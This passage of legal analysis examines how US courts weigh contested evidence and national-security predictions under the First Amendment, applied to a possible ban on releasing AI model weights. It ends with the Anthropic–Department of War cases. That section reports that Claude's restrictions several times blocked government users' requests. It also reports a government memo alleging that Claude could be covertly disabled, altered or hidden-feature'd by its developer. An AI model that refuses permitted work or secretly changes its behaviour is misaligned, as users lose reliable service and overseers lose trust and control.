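Breyer's approach would make it much easier for a government to win with contested evidence, but a ban on releasing weights could still fail. He stressed how little California's law restricted speech, and a ban that keeps weights from everyone is a much greater restriction.

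Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the founding generation did not understand freedom of speech to include a right to speak to children without going through their parents. His argument did not depend on the studies.

### Playboy and Alvarez

Scalia took the rule about uncertainty from United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group (2000), a case about sexually explicit cable channels. Imperfect scrambling sometimes let their pictures or sound through to homes that had not ordered them. The trial court had found only a handful of isolated incidents over 16 years, and the government had no survey showing how common the problem was. The Supreme Court said that the government need not compile a 10,000-page record or put off dealing with a real problem, but must present more than anecdote and supposition.

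A year after Brown, in United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Court struck down the Stolen Valor Act, a federal law that made it a crime to claim falsely to have received a military medal. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water district board, had said at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. The government argued that such lies make genuine medals less meaningful. Four justices, citing Brown, wrote that there must be a direct causal link between the restriction and the injury it is meant to prevent. They found no evidence that the public thought less of medals because of people like Alvarez, and they suggested that the government could publish a list of recipients online. Breyer and Justice Elena Kagan also voted to strike down the law but applied a less demanding test, so no majority endorsed this statement of the causation requirement.

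Researchers could have measured the harms in all three cases by surveying cable subscribers about stray broadcasts, following children who played violent games, and asking people what they thought of military medals. When a government has had years to collect such evidence and still has little, a court has some reason to suspect that the harm is small.

### Harms that have not happened

That inference is much weaker for a rare catastrophe. If an attack has a one percent chance of happening each year, there is about a 90 percent chance that a decade will pass without one. A court could therefore learn very little from ten quiet years about whether the risk was one percent a year or close to zero. A government that had to prove its case with the kind of data that California was expected to have might have to wait for the first attack.

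Alito raised a similar objection about video games. He thought many people would read the majority opinion as barring states from restricting children's access to violent games without evidence that "may not be realistically obtainable given the nature of the phenomenon". The objection is stronger for engineered pandemics, since researchers can at least observe children who play games.

A defender of Brown would reply that the rule is meant to stop governments from acting on this sort of fear. Scalia described a long series of similar alarms about dime novels, films, radio dramas, comic books, television and music lyrics. In 1915 the Court let states censor films because someone might use them for evil, and it did not reverse course until 1952. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a Senate committee that no home was secure while the crime comics industry existed in its present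 form, and he objected even to Superman. If a plausible prediction were enough, legislators could have suppressed all of these media. Scalia also wrote that some problems, such as antisemitism and political philosophies hostile to the Constitution, are more serious than violent games and still do not justify restricting speech.

This history is a good reason to distrust predictions that a new form of entertainment will corrupt its audience, but it is less helpful for judging a prediction about biological weapons. Critics of comic books worried about how they would shape children's character, and parents and teachers could respond by giving children better stories. Someone who uses a model to make a pathogen already wants to do it, so publishing a counterargument cannot prevent the harm. And if comic books had caused a crime wave, legislators could have corrected their mistake later, as Congress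 could have with cable television.

Still, the Court in Brown did not say that a government must wait for the harm to occur. Scalia wrote that proof that violent games make minors act aggressively "would at least be a beginning", which suggests that evidence about an intermediate step has some value. The Court's statement in Playboy that the government need not put off dealing with a real problem supports the same reading. A government defending a ban on publishing weights could offer strong evidence that a model helps people with the difficult parts of making a pathogen, and ask the court to infer the remaining steps to the harm. No court has decided whether that would be enough. Each inference adds uncertainty, which counts against the government under Brown, whereas Turner lets a legislature fill such gaps with reasonable predictions.

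### Chiles v. Salazar

The Supreme Court applied these principles again on March 31, 2026, in a case about psychotherapy. A 2019 Colorado law bars licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, challenged the law as it applied to her. Colorado said it had acted on mounting evidence linking such therapy to depression, anxiety and suicide attempts. The lower courts treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct and upheld it under rational basis review.

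In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that this was the wrong test. It found that the law, as applied to talk therapy, discriminated by viewpoint because a counselor could help a client accept a gay or transgender identity but could not help the client try to change it. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion quotes Brown and Playboy on how rarely a content-based restriction survives strict scrutiny. But the Court did not weigh Colorado's evidence. It sent the case back for the lower courts to apply the stricter standard, according to *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban* (Howe, 2026). The decision therefore did not change how much evidence strict scrutiny requires.

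Parts of the opinion still bear on what kind of evidence a government can use. Colorado had compared its law to malpractice suits, which can also punish a professional for bad advice. Gorsuch answered that a malpractice plaintiff must prove an injury and show that the professional's breach of duty caused it, while Colorado could punish a counselor without showing that she had hurt anyone.

Gorsuch was also unwilling to rely on professional consensus. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the sole dissenter, emphasized the medical profession's broad agreement that the therapy is ineffective and harmful. Gorsuch responded that the American Psychiatric Association had classified homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952. He argued that, by Colorado's logic, a state at that time could have barred counselors from affirming gay clients. This makes it harder to defer to professional associations as Breyer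 proposed in Brown. The passage concerns what counselors may say to clients, which is different from a virologist's testimony about whether a model's instructions would work. But a developer would probably quote it against a government that relied mainly on expert opinion.

Chiles also describes exceptions to strict scrutiny. One allows a less demanding test when a government restricts speech only because it is integrally related to unlawful conduct, as with offers to sell contraband. The government could argue that a model's help with a pathogen is integrally related to a crime. A developer would answer that it publishes the weights for everyone and that almost all users have lawful purposes.

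Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a content-based law that does not favor a viewpoint would have raised a harder question, because the Court sometimes relaxes its review when there is no realistic possibility that the government is suppressing ideas. She was discussing speech in doctors' and counselors' offices, and only two justices took this position. But a ban on weights that can help with pathogens does not favor a viewpoint, so the government would have good reason to cite her opinion.

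Critics of Chiles have focused on the choice of test. In Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar*, Jennifer Bard objects that the decision is the first to use the First Amendment to apply strict scrutiny to a state's power to protect children from harmful therapy. Nine months earlier, in Paxton, the Court had applied a more lenient test. Neither decision changed Brown's rule that the government bears the risk of uncertainty once strict scrutiny applies.

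Gorsuch also described Humanitarian Law Project as a case that demanded strict scrutiny. The government won that case largely on its predictions, so his description makes the result harder to reconcile with Brown.

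## Deference to national-security predictions: Humanitarian Law Project

In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project, decided a year before Brown, the Supreme Court upheld a content-based restriction that the federal government had defended with a prediction it could not prove. The Court ruled six to three that Congress could punish Americans for teaching a terrorist organization how to settle disputes peacefully. The majority accepted that such lessons could indirectly lead to more attacks, although the government had not identified any attack they had contributed to.

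### The material-support law

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support or resources" to a group that the Secretary of State has designated as a foreign terrorist organization. When the Supreme Court decided *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* in 2010, the maximum sentence was 15 years in prison, or life if someone died as a result. Material support includes money, weapons and lodging, but also training and expert advice. Training counts if it teaches a specific skill rather than general knowledge, and expert advice counts if it draws on scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew about the group's designation or its terrorism, but not that the defendant wanted to further the terrorism.

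In *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder*, Chesney compares the law to a trade embargo, with a terrorist organization in place of a hostile country. He adds that the law lets the government imprison people it considers dangerous but cannot connect to a particular plot.

In 1997 the Secretary of State designated 30 groups as foreign terrorist organizations. They included the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which sought an independent Kurdish state in southeastern Turkey, and the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), which sought a Tamil state in Sri Lanka. Both had killed many people and also did political and humanitarian work.

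The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights organization, wanted to teach PKK members how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully and petition bodies such as the United Nations. Several Tamil groups wanted to help the LTTE negotiate peace and to teach it how to apply for tsunami aid. The plaintiffs said they had supported the two organizations before Congress passed the law in 1996 and would again if it were legal. They sued in 1998. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the LTTE had lost its war, so the Court ruled only on the lessons for the PKK.

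### A "more demanding standard"

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, thought both sides took extreme positions on the First Amendment. The plaintiffs said that Congress had banned pure political speech. Roberts answered that they could still join the PKK, say whatever they liked about it and lobby the United Nations on its behalf. The government said that the law regulated conduct and should therefore face only intermediate scrutiny under O'Brien, the draft-card case.

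Roberts rejected that too, because whether the plaintiffs could speak to the PKK depended on what they said. The law made it a crime to teach the group how to petition the United Nations but allowed a talk that conveyed only general knowledge. He compared the case to Cohen v. California (1971), in which California used an ordinary law against disturbing the peace to convict a man for the offensive words on his jacket. In both cases, a law that mostly dealt with conduct applied to speakers because of their message.

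The Supreme Court therefore applied what it called "a more demanding standard" than intermediate scrutiny, but Roberts never called it strict scrutiny. Everyone agreed that fighting terrorism was an interest of the highest order, so he asked whether the ban was necessary to serve it, as a court applying strict scrutiny would. But he did not look for a less restrictive law that would work as well. The obvious candidate was a law that punished only people who intended to further terrorism. Roberts refused to read an intent requirement into the statute because Congress had included one in two neighboring provisions and left it out of this one, and he did not ask whether a statute with that requirement would prevent less terrorism.

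### From peaceful lessons to attacks

The plaintiffs argued that their lessons would help only with the PKK's lawful activities. Roberts treated this as an empirical question about whether terrorist organizations keep their peaceful and violent work apart. He described several ways peaceful help could lead to violence.

The Court reasoned that outside help frees up resources. If volunteers train an organization's negotiators for nothing, it can spend the money it saves on explosives. Help also makes a group look more legitimate, so it can more easily survive, recruit members and raise funds, which makes further attacks possible. Help from Americans could also strain the country's alliances. Turkey, a NATO ally, was fighting the PKK and was unlikely to be reassured that Americans were supporting only the group's legitimate activities. The United States might then lose some of the foreign cooperation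 it needs to prevent attacks.

Roberts also thought the PKK could misuse the lessons themselves. It might open peace talks to gain time to recover from setbacks, or use what it learned about international law to "threaten, manipulate, and disrupt". If it learned to petition for relief, it might obtain money and spend it on violence.

The main evidence for these claims came from Congress and the State Department. In 1996 Congress found that foreign terrorist organizations are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution to them facilitates that conduct. It also repealed an exception for humanitarian aid to people not directly involved in terrorism, which Roberts took as a sign that Congress had considered and rejected the plaintiffs' argument.

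The State Department's evidence was an affidavit by one of its officials, Kenneth McKune. He wrote that more than 22,000 people had died in the PKK's insurgency. He also wrote that terrorist groups do not keep the money they raise for charity separate from the money they spend on violence, and that some had used charitable donations to buy arms and explosives. He reported that the United Nations had to close a Kurdish refugee camp in northern Iraq after the PKK took control of it. He concluded that any material support was "highly likely" to end up benefiting a group's terrorism, whatever the donor intended.

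This was good evidence that the PKK was deadly and that money given to such groups can end up paying for weapons. It was much weaker evidence about legal training. The most relevant example was the refugee camp, where the PKK had abused a humanitarian institution. Roberts reasoned that lessons in dealing with the United Nations could have helped it do so, but he did not say anyone had given the PKK such lessons before it took over the camp. Nor did he cite any harm from the support the plaintiffs said they had provided before 1996.

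### The pieces of the puzzle

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, wanted specific facts showing that the planned lessons would support terrorism. Roberts called this "a dangerous requirement". He wrote that threats to national security change, information about them can be hard to obtain, and the effects of a given act are hard to assess, so the government must often rely on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". He also described the law as preventive because it punishes people for making attacks more likely, not for the attacks themselves.

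In the sentence governments have most reason to quote, he then wrote that a government seeking to prevent imminent harms in international affairs and national security does not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before courts give weight to its factual conclusions.

Suppose the government can show that a group kills people, has abused humanitarian institutions and once used a ceasefire to regroup, but cannot show that lessons in negotiation would lead to another attack. Under Brown, that lack of proof would count against the government. In Humanitarian Law Project, the Court accepted the judgment of Congress and the executive in place of that proof. It had deferred to Congress in much the same way in Turner, but the law in Humanitarian Law Project was content-based.

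The sentence still leaves room for judges to evaluate the government's evidence. They can give weight to a conclusion without automatically accepting it, and the word "conclusively" implies that the government must offer some connection between the pieces. Roberts said that the Court had "persuasive evidence" before it.

The reference to imminent harms is harder to interpret, because Roberts did not identify any imminent attack. He may have been thinking of the PKK's insurgency, which was still going on. An opponent could argue that the passage does not apply to a danger that may be years away, while a government would answer that the Court did not insist on imminence in that case.

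### Limits on the ruling

In one of several limits on the decision, Roberts wrote that courts defer to the government's factual conclusions on national security but not to its reading of the First Amendment. Judges give weight to an official's view that a group will misuse legal training, but they decide for themselves whether the Constitution allows Congress to ban the training.

The ruling covers only speech addressed to a designated foreign group, directed by it, or coordinated with it. The State Department had designated a limited number of groups, and each could ask a court to review its designation. Roberts considered it most important that Congress had not restricted independent advocacy. He said the Court was not suggesting that restricting independent speech would be constitutional, even if the government showed that the speech benefited foreign terrorists. He also left open whether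 Congress could extend the ban to support for domestic organizations.

The plaintiffs also planned political advocacy. Independent advocacy was legal, and they had not said how closely they would coordinate the rest with the PKK or the LTTE. The Court refused to guess and ruled against them on that claim. Roberts warned that other applications of the law to speech might be unconstitutional.

A developer that posts model weights online normally does not coordinate with a terrorist group, so it would argue that posting them is independent speech, which the Court left out of its holding. The government could reply that Roberts was protecting the expression of opinions, while weights that help people make pathogens provide a skill. The opinion gives some support to that distinction, since the law allowed Americans to speak for the PKK's cause but not to train its members. But the law banned training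 only when it was given to a designated group.

### Breyer's dissent

Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, agreed that preventing terrorism was a compelling interest but questioned how banning these lessons would serve it. He regarded teaching people to use international law and petition the United Nations as political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. Coordinating with a group did not remove that protection, he reasoned, because the Constitution also protects freedom of association. He would have applied strict scrutiny, but he doubted the ban could survive even the intermediate test used in Turner.

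Breyer first examined the claim that help frees up resources, so that a group receiving money or food can spend its own funds on weapons. He saw no obvious way that learning to petition the United Nations would do this, and he wrote that the government had offered no empirical information to support the claim. McKune's affidavit discussed funds, financing and goods. Congress's finding about contributions was very general, and Breyer thought it more naturally referred to money, goods and services that a group could divert to violence. The majority replied in a footnote that support for a group's lawful activities helps it attract money and goods, even if the group cannot divert that support.

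Breyer wrote that the argument about legitimacy had "no natural stopping place", because almost anything people say on behalf of a group may make it look more respectable. The law allowed independent support, which probably does this better than support coordinated with the group. Roberts answered that Congress had chosen a stopping place by banning only coordinated support. Breyer thought that line was arbitrary if the purpose was to deny terrorists legitimacy, and unworkable because nobody can organize a class for a group without coordinating with it.

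He found the same argument inconsistent with the Court's Communist Party decisions. The justices had accepted Congress's findings that the party belonged to a world movement that used espionage, sabotage and terrorism. They still protected people who joined it to pursue only its peaceful aims, even though their membership presumably made the party look more legitimate.

Breyer was most critical of the prediction that the PKK would misuse the lessons. He wrote that neither Congress nor the government had argued that the PKK might negotiate to gain time. The majority's only evidence was a book the government had not cited, which apparently said only that the PKK had once suspended its armed struggle and later resumed it. Breyer also thought the majority had misunderstood what the plaintiffs meant by "relief". The record showed that they wanted to teach the PKK to seek recognition under the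 Geneva Conventions rather than money.

His broader objection was that students can put almost any knowledge to bad use. If informed speculation about misuse were enough, the government could ban the teaching of any subject by invoking national security. The objection also applies to many scientific publications and most capable AI models. But it is strongest for a subject like human rights law, where many ill-defined steps separate the lesson from a death, and weaker for a lesson in making a weapon, which is much more closely connected to the harm.

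Breyer would have deferred to the government on some questions, including relations with Turkey, but not on whether those relations justified making speech a crime. He also saw no evidence that Congress had reached a judgment the Court could defer to about these particular activities. He would have interpreted the law as punishing this kind of speech only if the speaker knew or intended that it would help a group's terrorism. The prosecution could meet that requirement by showing that the speaker knew such help was significantly likely. He would have sent the case back for the lower courts to examine the plaintiffs' plans under that rule.

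### Why the government won here and California lost

The stricter test for content-based laws cannot fully explain why the federal government did better than California, since the material-support law was content-based too.

The most obvious difference is the subject. Roberts reasoned that judges know much less than the government about foreign threats, quoting an earlier opinion's remark that few judges "begin the day with briefings" on them. California's case rested mostly on published psychological studies, which judges could read even if they struggled to evaluate them. By that logic, a court has more reason to defer to officials about which groups want biological weapons than about whether a published experiment shows that a model helps novices.

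It also matters who made the judgment. In Humanitarian Law Project, Congress and the State Department agreed on the facts, and the Constitution gives both a role in defense and foreign affairs. In Brown, a single state legislature had acted on a matter unrelated to either. But Congress's participation is not enough. In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), decided in the same term as Humanitarian Law Project, the Court refused to defer to Congress's judgment about corporate spending on elections. Calvert and Hayes (2012), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, attribute the contrast to national security, which was at stake only in Humanitarian Law Project.

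The audiences also differed. The PKK was already killing people, so the government only had to connect the lessons to that violence, without showing that anyone in the audience was inclined to it. California was worried about children in general, most of whom would never seriously hurt anyone, and it had to show that the games would make some of them more aggressive. People who download a model are more like the children, since nearly all of them have harmless purposes and the developer does not know who the others are.

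The federal government had less data than California, which oddly worked in its favor. California had experiments that measured the effects of violent games, and Scalia could dismiss those effects as tiny. No one had measured whether legal training increased the PKK's attacks, so the plaintiffs had no measured effect to dismiss as small. The government relied on the PKK's past conduct and an official's general conclusion. Calvert, Bunker and Bissell argue in *Social Science, Media Effects & The Supreme Court* that the majority in Brown set the bar for social-science evidence exceedingly high, perhaps too high. If the Court had held McKune's affidavit to the same standard, it would probably have found the evidence insufficient.

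Part of the explanation may be that mostly different justices made up the two majorities. Only Scalia and Anthony Kennedy joined both majority opinions, according to the lists of justices in Calvert and Hayes and on Justia. Ginsburg and Sotomayor voted for the speakers in both cases. Elena Kagan argued Humanitarian Law Project for the government as solicitor general, then joined the Court and voted against California in Brown.

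Breyer did the opposite, demanding specific evidence from the federal government and then deferring to California. He seems to have asked for more evidence when the burden on speech was greater. In Humanitarian Law Project, the plaintiffs risked 15 years in prison for political speech, and Breyer found no evidence about the lessons they planned to give. California had studies about the games it restricted, and Breyer considered its law a modest burden on speech. These differences make the two dissents easier to reconcile than a Digital Media Law Project blog post suggests in expressing astonishment that the same justice wrote both.

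### Competing readings

SCOTUSblog's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* summarizes the holding as allowing the government to ban nonviolent support for terrorist organizations, including legal services and advice. The Court's decision was narrower, since Roberts approved the ban only for the two kinds of teaching the plaintiffs had described. Chesney, who prefers a narrow reading, thinks the majority was right within the bounds it set but settled relatively little about closer cases, such as a lawyer who files a brief for a designated group. He also notes that few if any of the government's prosecutions had involved conduct like the plaintiffs', although the threat of prosecution can still discourage speech.

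Scholars also disagree about how much the result owed to deference. Chesney observes that the majority deferred to Congress and the executive but also concluded that they were right. If so, the government might have won without any deference, and the passage about the puzzle was less important than it looks. Calvert and Hayes give deference a much larger role. They call it a "judicial wildcard" that justices can play under any level of scrutiny to help a law survive, and they quote Peter Margulies's criticism of the decision as "an unnecessary expansion of deference". Their view fits the evidence about legal training better, because the majority's own reasoning explains how the lessons could have caused harm but relies on the government's judgment that they probably would.

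Heins (2013), in *Political Speech in the 21st Century*, discusses the case alongside the Communist Party cases. In one of these, Scales v. United States (1961), the Court required proof that a party member specifically intended to bring about the government's violent overthrow. Roberts distinguished Scales by saying that the material-support law does not punish membership. Chesney, who is otherwise sympathetic to the majority, is not sure this is entirely correct. The law forbids people to provide "personnel", which can mean placing themselves under a group's direction. He regards this part of the law as a kind of ban on membership and suggests that Scales may require proof of intent for it.

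The level of scrutiny applied in Humanitarian Law Project has become clearer since 2010. Chesney read the opinion as applying strict scrutiny, and the Supreme Court (2025) agreed in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton. The majority counted Humanitarian Law Project as the only First Amendment case in which the Court had held that a law triggered strict scrutiny and survived it. It called this "an unusual application" of the test because the analysis had relied on deference to the executive about national security and foreign affairs. It cited Brown's refusal to defer as an example of what strict scrutiny normally involves. A government can therefore win under strict scrutiny without the proof of causation that California lacked in Brown, but it must first persuade a court that its prediction deserves the same unusual deference.

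## How courts have used that deference since 2010

Since Humanitarian Law Project, the federal government has asked courts to trust its national-security judgment in disputes over a Chinese-controlled app, surveillance statistics, human rights lawyers and an AI company. It has won some and lost others. None of these cases concerned published model weights, but they show more clearly than the 2010 opinion what judges look for before they defer.

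### TikTok and China

In 2024 Congress made it illegal for companies to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless its parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of the American operation. Congress worried that China could use the app to collect data about Americans and to secretly shape what they watched. TikTok and a group of its users challenged the law, which could have shut down an app with more than 170 million American users.

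The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). It assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny because the concern about data was unrelated to what people said on the app. The concern about manipulation was harder to call content-neutral, but the Court avoided that problem by concluding that Congress would have passed the law for the data concern alone.

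The U.S. government had detailed evidence that China could get the data TikTok collects. Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist Chinese intelligence work and to give the Chinese government access to the data it holds. TikTok collects users' locations and private messages. With a user's permission, it can also read the phone's contact list, which contains details of people who may never have used the app. China had spent years assembling data on Americans for its intelligence services. American officials negotiated with ByteDance over a security agreement throughout 2021 and 2022 but decided that the company's proposal would not reduce the risk enough.

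The Court did not find that China had used TikTok in this way. TikTok argued that China probably never would, because China had more effective ways to get the same information. This was an argument about marginal risk, but the Court did not compare what China could learn from TikTok with what it could learn elsewhere. It quoted Turner and asked only whether one could reasonably infer from substantial evidence that China might demand the data. It then cited Humanitarian Law Project and gave "substantial respect" to the government's informed judgment.

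The Court thus added national-security deference to the deference that content-neutral laws already get under Turner. A government that receives both seems to need little evidence of how likely the harm is, as long as it can show that a foreign adversary is able and inclined to cause it.

TikTok also pointed out that other apps collect just as much data. A similar gap in coverage had helped defeat California's video game law in Brown. In TikTok's case, the Court answered that Congress did not have to address every part of a problem at once, and that TikTok's size and exposure to Chinese control justified singling it out.

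In the ABA Journal, the law professor Erwin Chemerinsky criticized the Court for not testing whether the threat was real. His criticism is fair about the threat's probability but less fair about China's ability to get the data, which the Court described at some length and TikTok barely disputed.

The justices, who ruled a week after hearing argument, warned against reading the decision too broadly. They wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis, and stressed that TikTok could keep operating if ByteDance sold it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, doubted that the law was content-neutral but thought the government had a compelling interest in any case. The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, had earlier upheld the law on the assumption that strict scrutiny applied, so the evidence may have been strong enough to meet that harder test too.

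Gorsuch admitted that he did not know whether the law would work, because a determined adversary might replace one surveillance app with another, but he did not think the government had to resolve that doubt before acting. The same doubt applies to a ban on publishing American weights.

President Donald Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcing the law, and TikTok's American business eventually moved into a joint venture with majority-American ownership. The delays came too late to affect the Supreme Court's ruling, but they are hard to reconcile with a threat that had seemed serious enough to close an app used by half the country.

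### Evidence that only the judges see

In 2014 Twitter wanted to publish a report giving only totals for the national-security requests for user data it had received in the second half of 2013. According to the court's summary of *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*, the FBI decided that the numbers were classified and let Twitter publish the report only with those parts blacked out, so Twitter sued.

In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because the restriction depended on the content of the report, but it still ruled for the government. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

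The government predicted that foreign adversaries could use the totals to work out what the United States was monitoring. For instance, if a platform reported no requests for several years, a foreign spy might conclude that it was safe for sending messages. The judges read public and classified declarations from officials. Judge Daniel Bress wrote that these had enabled the court "to appreciate why" publication was risky (Fortune, 2023). He could not reveal the contents of the classified ones, but he wrote that the government had given "a sufficiently specific explanation" of how the totals alone could lead to grave or imminent harm (quoted in Law Commentary).

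The history of the case suggests that this detail made the difference. In 2017 the trial judge refused to rule for the government because it had offered only a general explanation of the danger. She ruled for it in 2020 after reading a fuller classified declaration, which made much the same forecast but explained its basis.

Twitter's lawyers never saw the classified declarations, so no one in court could argue that the declarations were mistaken. The digital-rights group EFF called the ruling a new low in judicial deference and objected that it allowed a prior restraint, although the Supreme Court had refused to allow one in the Pentagon Papers case.

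The Supreme Court was more cautious in TikTok. The government had filed classified evidence there too, but the Court wrote in a footnote that it had relied only on the public record. Justice Gorsuch welcomed that choice because he thought secret evidence raised obvious constitutional concerns. People should normally have a chance to show that the evidence against them is untrue, he wrote, and he suggested that Congress or the committee that drafts court rules might find a way to give them that chance. The other justices did not explain why they had left the classified evidence aside, so lower courts can probably keep doing what the Ninth Circuit did.

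Secret evidence would very likely come up in a case about model weights. A test that identifies which steps in making a pathogen a model can help with is sensitive, and the government might classify the results for the same reason it wanted to stop the release. A developer would be better able to respond than Twitter was, because it has the model and can run its own tests, whereas Twitter had no good way to find out what a foreign intelligence service could infer from its report. The developer would have more trouble responding to intelligence about who is trying to obtain biological weapons. If a judge read that intelligence without the developer seeing it, the developer could neither check it nor suggest another interpretation.

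### Sanctions and the International Criminal Court

The government lost Smith v. Trump (2025) because the speech it restricted had little to do with the danger it described. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which had investigated Americans and issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. His order declared these activities a threat to national security and prohibited Americans from providing services to the court's prosecutor. Violators could be imprisoned.

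Two American human rights advocates sued in federal court in Maine. Matthew Smith had worked with the prosecutor's office on atrocities against the Rohingya, a minority from Myanmar, and Akila Radhakrishnan had worked with it on crimes against women in Afghanistan. Both stopped this work because they feared punishment.

In July 2025 Judge Nancy Torresen temporarily barred the government from enforcing this part of the order against them. She thought it probably restricted substantially more speech than necessary, which is enough to fail even intermediate scrutiny. The government wanted to protect Americans and their allies from prosecution, but the order covered any help to the prosecutor, even in cases that involved neither.

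The order resembled the law in Humanitarian Law Project because both banned services to a designated foreign recipient. That case's argument about freed-up resources could also apply here, since a volunteer who documents crimes in Myanmar leaves the prosecutor with more money to investigate Israelis. But Congress had made no finding about the prosecutor like its 1996 finding about terrorist organizations. Without one, the argument depends entirely on the connection between the work on Myanmar and the investigation of Israelis.

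Judge Torresen could rule for the two advocates without doubting the president's forecast, because she only had to ask whether restricting their speech would address the threat. A ban on publishing model weights could fail for the same reason if it covered models that don't help with pathogens, however serious the danger from models that do.

### The export order on hosted models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required a license before foreign nationals could use two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This is the closest the federal government has come to restricting a general-purpose AI model because of what people might do with it. The department was worried about cyberattacks, not biology. Anthropic ran both models on its own servers and had not published their weights, so the order limited who could use a service.

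The department later eased the requirement. Legion LegalTech sued over the order, but the case ended without a ruling, so no judge decided whether the First Amendment applied or how much evidence the department needed. The episode shows that the government is willing to act on a forecast of AI misuse, but it set no precedent for courts.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

A different dispute between the government and Anthropic did produce rulings, and they conflict. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended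 them.

On February 27, 2026, the day after Amodei announced that Anthropic would not give in, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. An AEI overview points out that he relied on two statutes, which partly explains why the case went to two courts. Anthropic told both courts that the government was punishing it for its speech.

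Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures in March. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She applied the courts' separate test for retaliation instead of intermediate or strict scrutiny. Under that test, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures, the government had to prove that it would have taken them anyway.

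The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary of war. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses explained that the company cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and that the department and outside companies test each new version first. The government offered no contrary evidence. It instead cited the risk that Anthropic might hide something in a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's opaque model. The only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that the department no longer trusted the company, largely because of what Anthropic had said to the press.

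Lin also doubted that the officials believed their own forecast. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Michael had dated his memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation it was supposed to justify. He was also negotiating the contract at the time, and the department's rules assign such assessments to its intelligence under secretary. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one, and the department could have stopped using Claude through its ordinary purchasing powers.

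She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security. But she quoted the statement in Humanitarian Law Project that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role", and concluded that the government would lose even under deferential review.

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. The case concerned only Hegseth's decision under the second statute to exclude Claude from the department's own supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for the decision. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed the department to use Claude in a military operation overseas. The department therefore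 could not be certain that Claude would work as intended. Katsas rejected the First Amendment claim because, in his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

The same judges had declined in April to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital technology during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned at the May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented from the September ruling.

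### How two courts reached opposite results

The courts differed partly because they were applying different statutes. Lin's defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a company that openly insists on its terms. The D.C. Circuit's refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, so the government did not have to portray Anthropic as an enemy. Lin was also reviewing much broader measures, and it is hard to see how barring military contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work would protect a weapons system.

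The judges also interpreted some of the same events differently. One of the refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested the agency was dissatisfied. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in the overseas operation when talking to a software vendor, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Lin did not think these incidents justified a fear of sabotage, but Katsas thought a military customer could reasonably find them worrying.

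Both could be right about that. A customer may sensibly drop a supplier that seems unreliable without any evidence that the supplier is plotting against it, and Lin agreed that the department could choose whichever AI company it liked. Their disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile. Michael's memo strongly supports Lin's view, since it lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Against that view, Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years without being punished, and the measures came only after it refused the contract term.

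Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

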